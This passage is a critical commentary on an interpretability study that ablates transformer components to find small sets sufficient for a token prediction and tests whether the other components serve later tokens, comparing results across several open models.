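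The final normalization may also explain some of the shortfall, since a smaller divisor increases every positive logit. If a removal is predicted to lower a typical baseline logit of 12.3 by 6 but lowers it by only 3, the divisor would have to shrink by about a third to explain the whole difference. That seems too large a change for a handful of components to cause, so normalization probably explains only a small part of the shortfall here. Its effect can be larger, as in GPT-2, where the raw logits are large and negative and the ratio of actual to predicted damage was below zero.

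These responses also make it harder to find the components that a prediction needs. Oskin removed the top contributor, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, until the prediction changed. In four models, removing more components after that restored the original prediction in 11 to 28% of cases, so Oskin checked each number of removed components instead of using a faster search.

In the baseline, the median prediction changed after 13 removals, while removing the same number of random components rarely changed the prediction. The median excludes the 27% of predictions that never changed, however many components were removed from the list of strongest contributors. Oskin removed the components together, in order of credit, so many of the 13 may be dispensable individually. In the earlier example where the model predicts "have", removing a single attention channel in layer 1 was enough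 to change the prediction.

### Eight components that are enough

A set of components can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, as when either of two components could produce the token alone. Oskin therefore ran a separate search for small sufficient sets, zeroing every component outside the set at the position and checking whether the model still output the same token.

The search starts from the components whose removal changes the prediction. If these alone don't produce the token, it is usually because some of them no longer receive the input they depend on. The search finds the component whose contribution has fallen the most, adds back the components that supply its input, and repeats this until the set produces the token. It then drops every component that isn't needed to produce it.

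Oskin applied this search to 150 of the baseline's predictions and excluded the 12% for which the token's embedding alone gave the right answer. The search succeeded on 115 predictions, with a median of 8 components out of 46,080. Eight random components never reproduced the token, and the eight with the highest direct credit did so 7% of the time.

This result is striking but easy to overstate. The search checks at every step whether the known token has come back, so it shows that a small sufficient set exists but couldn't predict the model's output. The random control is also weaker than it looks. There are about 5 × 10³² ways to choose 8 components from 46,080, so sufficient sets could be very numerous and still be far too rare to turn up in a random draw. A better control would run the same search for a token the model did not choose. If that search often succeeded, the sets would show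 more about the power of the search than about how the model reached its answer.

Oskin found that sufficient sets aren't unique. Starting the search from random components worked almost as often, and the resulting set usually shared some members with the original, but in a fifth of cases it shared none. Oskin takes this as a sign that the model can reach the same answer in several ways. The finding also means no single set of eight components can be called the mechanism behind a prediction.

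When kept sets were tested in other contexts, where the intact model predicts a different token, only 7% still produced the original token. The sets therefore depend on context rather than simply forcing a fixed word, which counts somewhat in their favor.

The whole model still runs at the other positions in the text, and any attention channels in the set can bring in information computed there. The result is therefore about how much has to happen at one position, and it doesn't mean that eight components could replace the whole model.

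Zeroing nearly everything else leaves the stream in a state that never occurs in normal use. To check whether this matters, Oskin replaced the removed components' output with that of the fixed maps instead of zeros. With a slightly different search, the median set had 18 components when the maps were used and 16 when zeros were used. This suggests that the order of magnitude is right, though the comparison leaves out the quarter of predictions that the maps get right on their own.

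In twelve models from other developers, the median set had between 2 and 16 components, and the median was only 2 in the two largest models, which have 7 billion parameters each. Oskin suggests that as models grow, a smaller share of the model is responsible for each prediction. It may simply be that a larger pool of components makes it easier to find two that produce a given token from a nearly empty stream. The search also failed more often on some of these models, succeeding on 32 of 60 predictions in Qwen2.5-7B and 60 of 150 in Llama-3.2-1B. The failures may well be the predictions that need larger sets.

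### Whether the other components serve later tokens

Few components are enough for the current token, and Oskin argues that the others at that position are not preparing information for later tokens. The evidence is the test described earlier, which keeps either the components with the most direct credit (a median of 57 here) or the same number of random ones. At the predicted token, keeping the credited components does about a quarter as much damage as keeping the random ones. At later tokens, the damage is nearly the same, with a median ratio of 0.98 to 0.99.

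Both versions remove nearly all the components, so they can do equal damage even if a position stores information for later tokens. Suppose a position holds 100 units of this information, spread evenly over all 46,080 components. Keeping either the 57 credited components or 57 random ones preserves 0.12 units. The damage ratio is then 1.00, even though nearly everything the later tokens needed is gone. The experiment does show that the components behind the current prediction hold no unusually large share of the information later tokens use.

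The pattern also varies more between models than the baseline suggests. In this table, a value of 1 means that keeping the credited components is no better than keeping random ones:

| Model | At the predicted token | Next 16 tokens | Next 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 125M | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, 124M | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| OPT, 125M | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
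| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

In OLMo-2, the credited components are barely better than random ones, even for the token they are supposed to explain. In SmolLM2, they help with later tokens about as much as with the current one. So the baseline result, a large advantage for the current token and none for later tokens, isn't a general property of transformers.

The small rise in the baseline's loss on later tokens suggests that a single position matters only modestly to them. But the test leaves the token's own embedding in the stream, so information about which word was there is still available to later positions. They can also attend to all other positions as normal, including neighbouring ones that may hold much of the same information.

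Oskin's result doesn't conflict with Csordás and colleagues' finding that early layers matter for future tokens. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at every position up to a certain point, so no neighbouring position could supply what that layer would have written. They also recorded the largest effect on maths problems, where a later step may depend on one particular number. Oskin cleared almost all the layers' work at one position in ordinary web text and reported the median effect, and most words there probably matter little to what comes 16 tokens later. The layers' work at a typical position could be dispensable even if the early layers' work across all positions is essential.

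Oskin's test also can't show which layers later tokens rely on, because it zeroes components at every depth together. Zeroing the early and late components at a position separately would show this. If the results for Llama apply here too, nearly all of the damage to later tokens should come from zeroing the early components.
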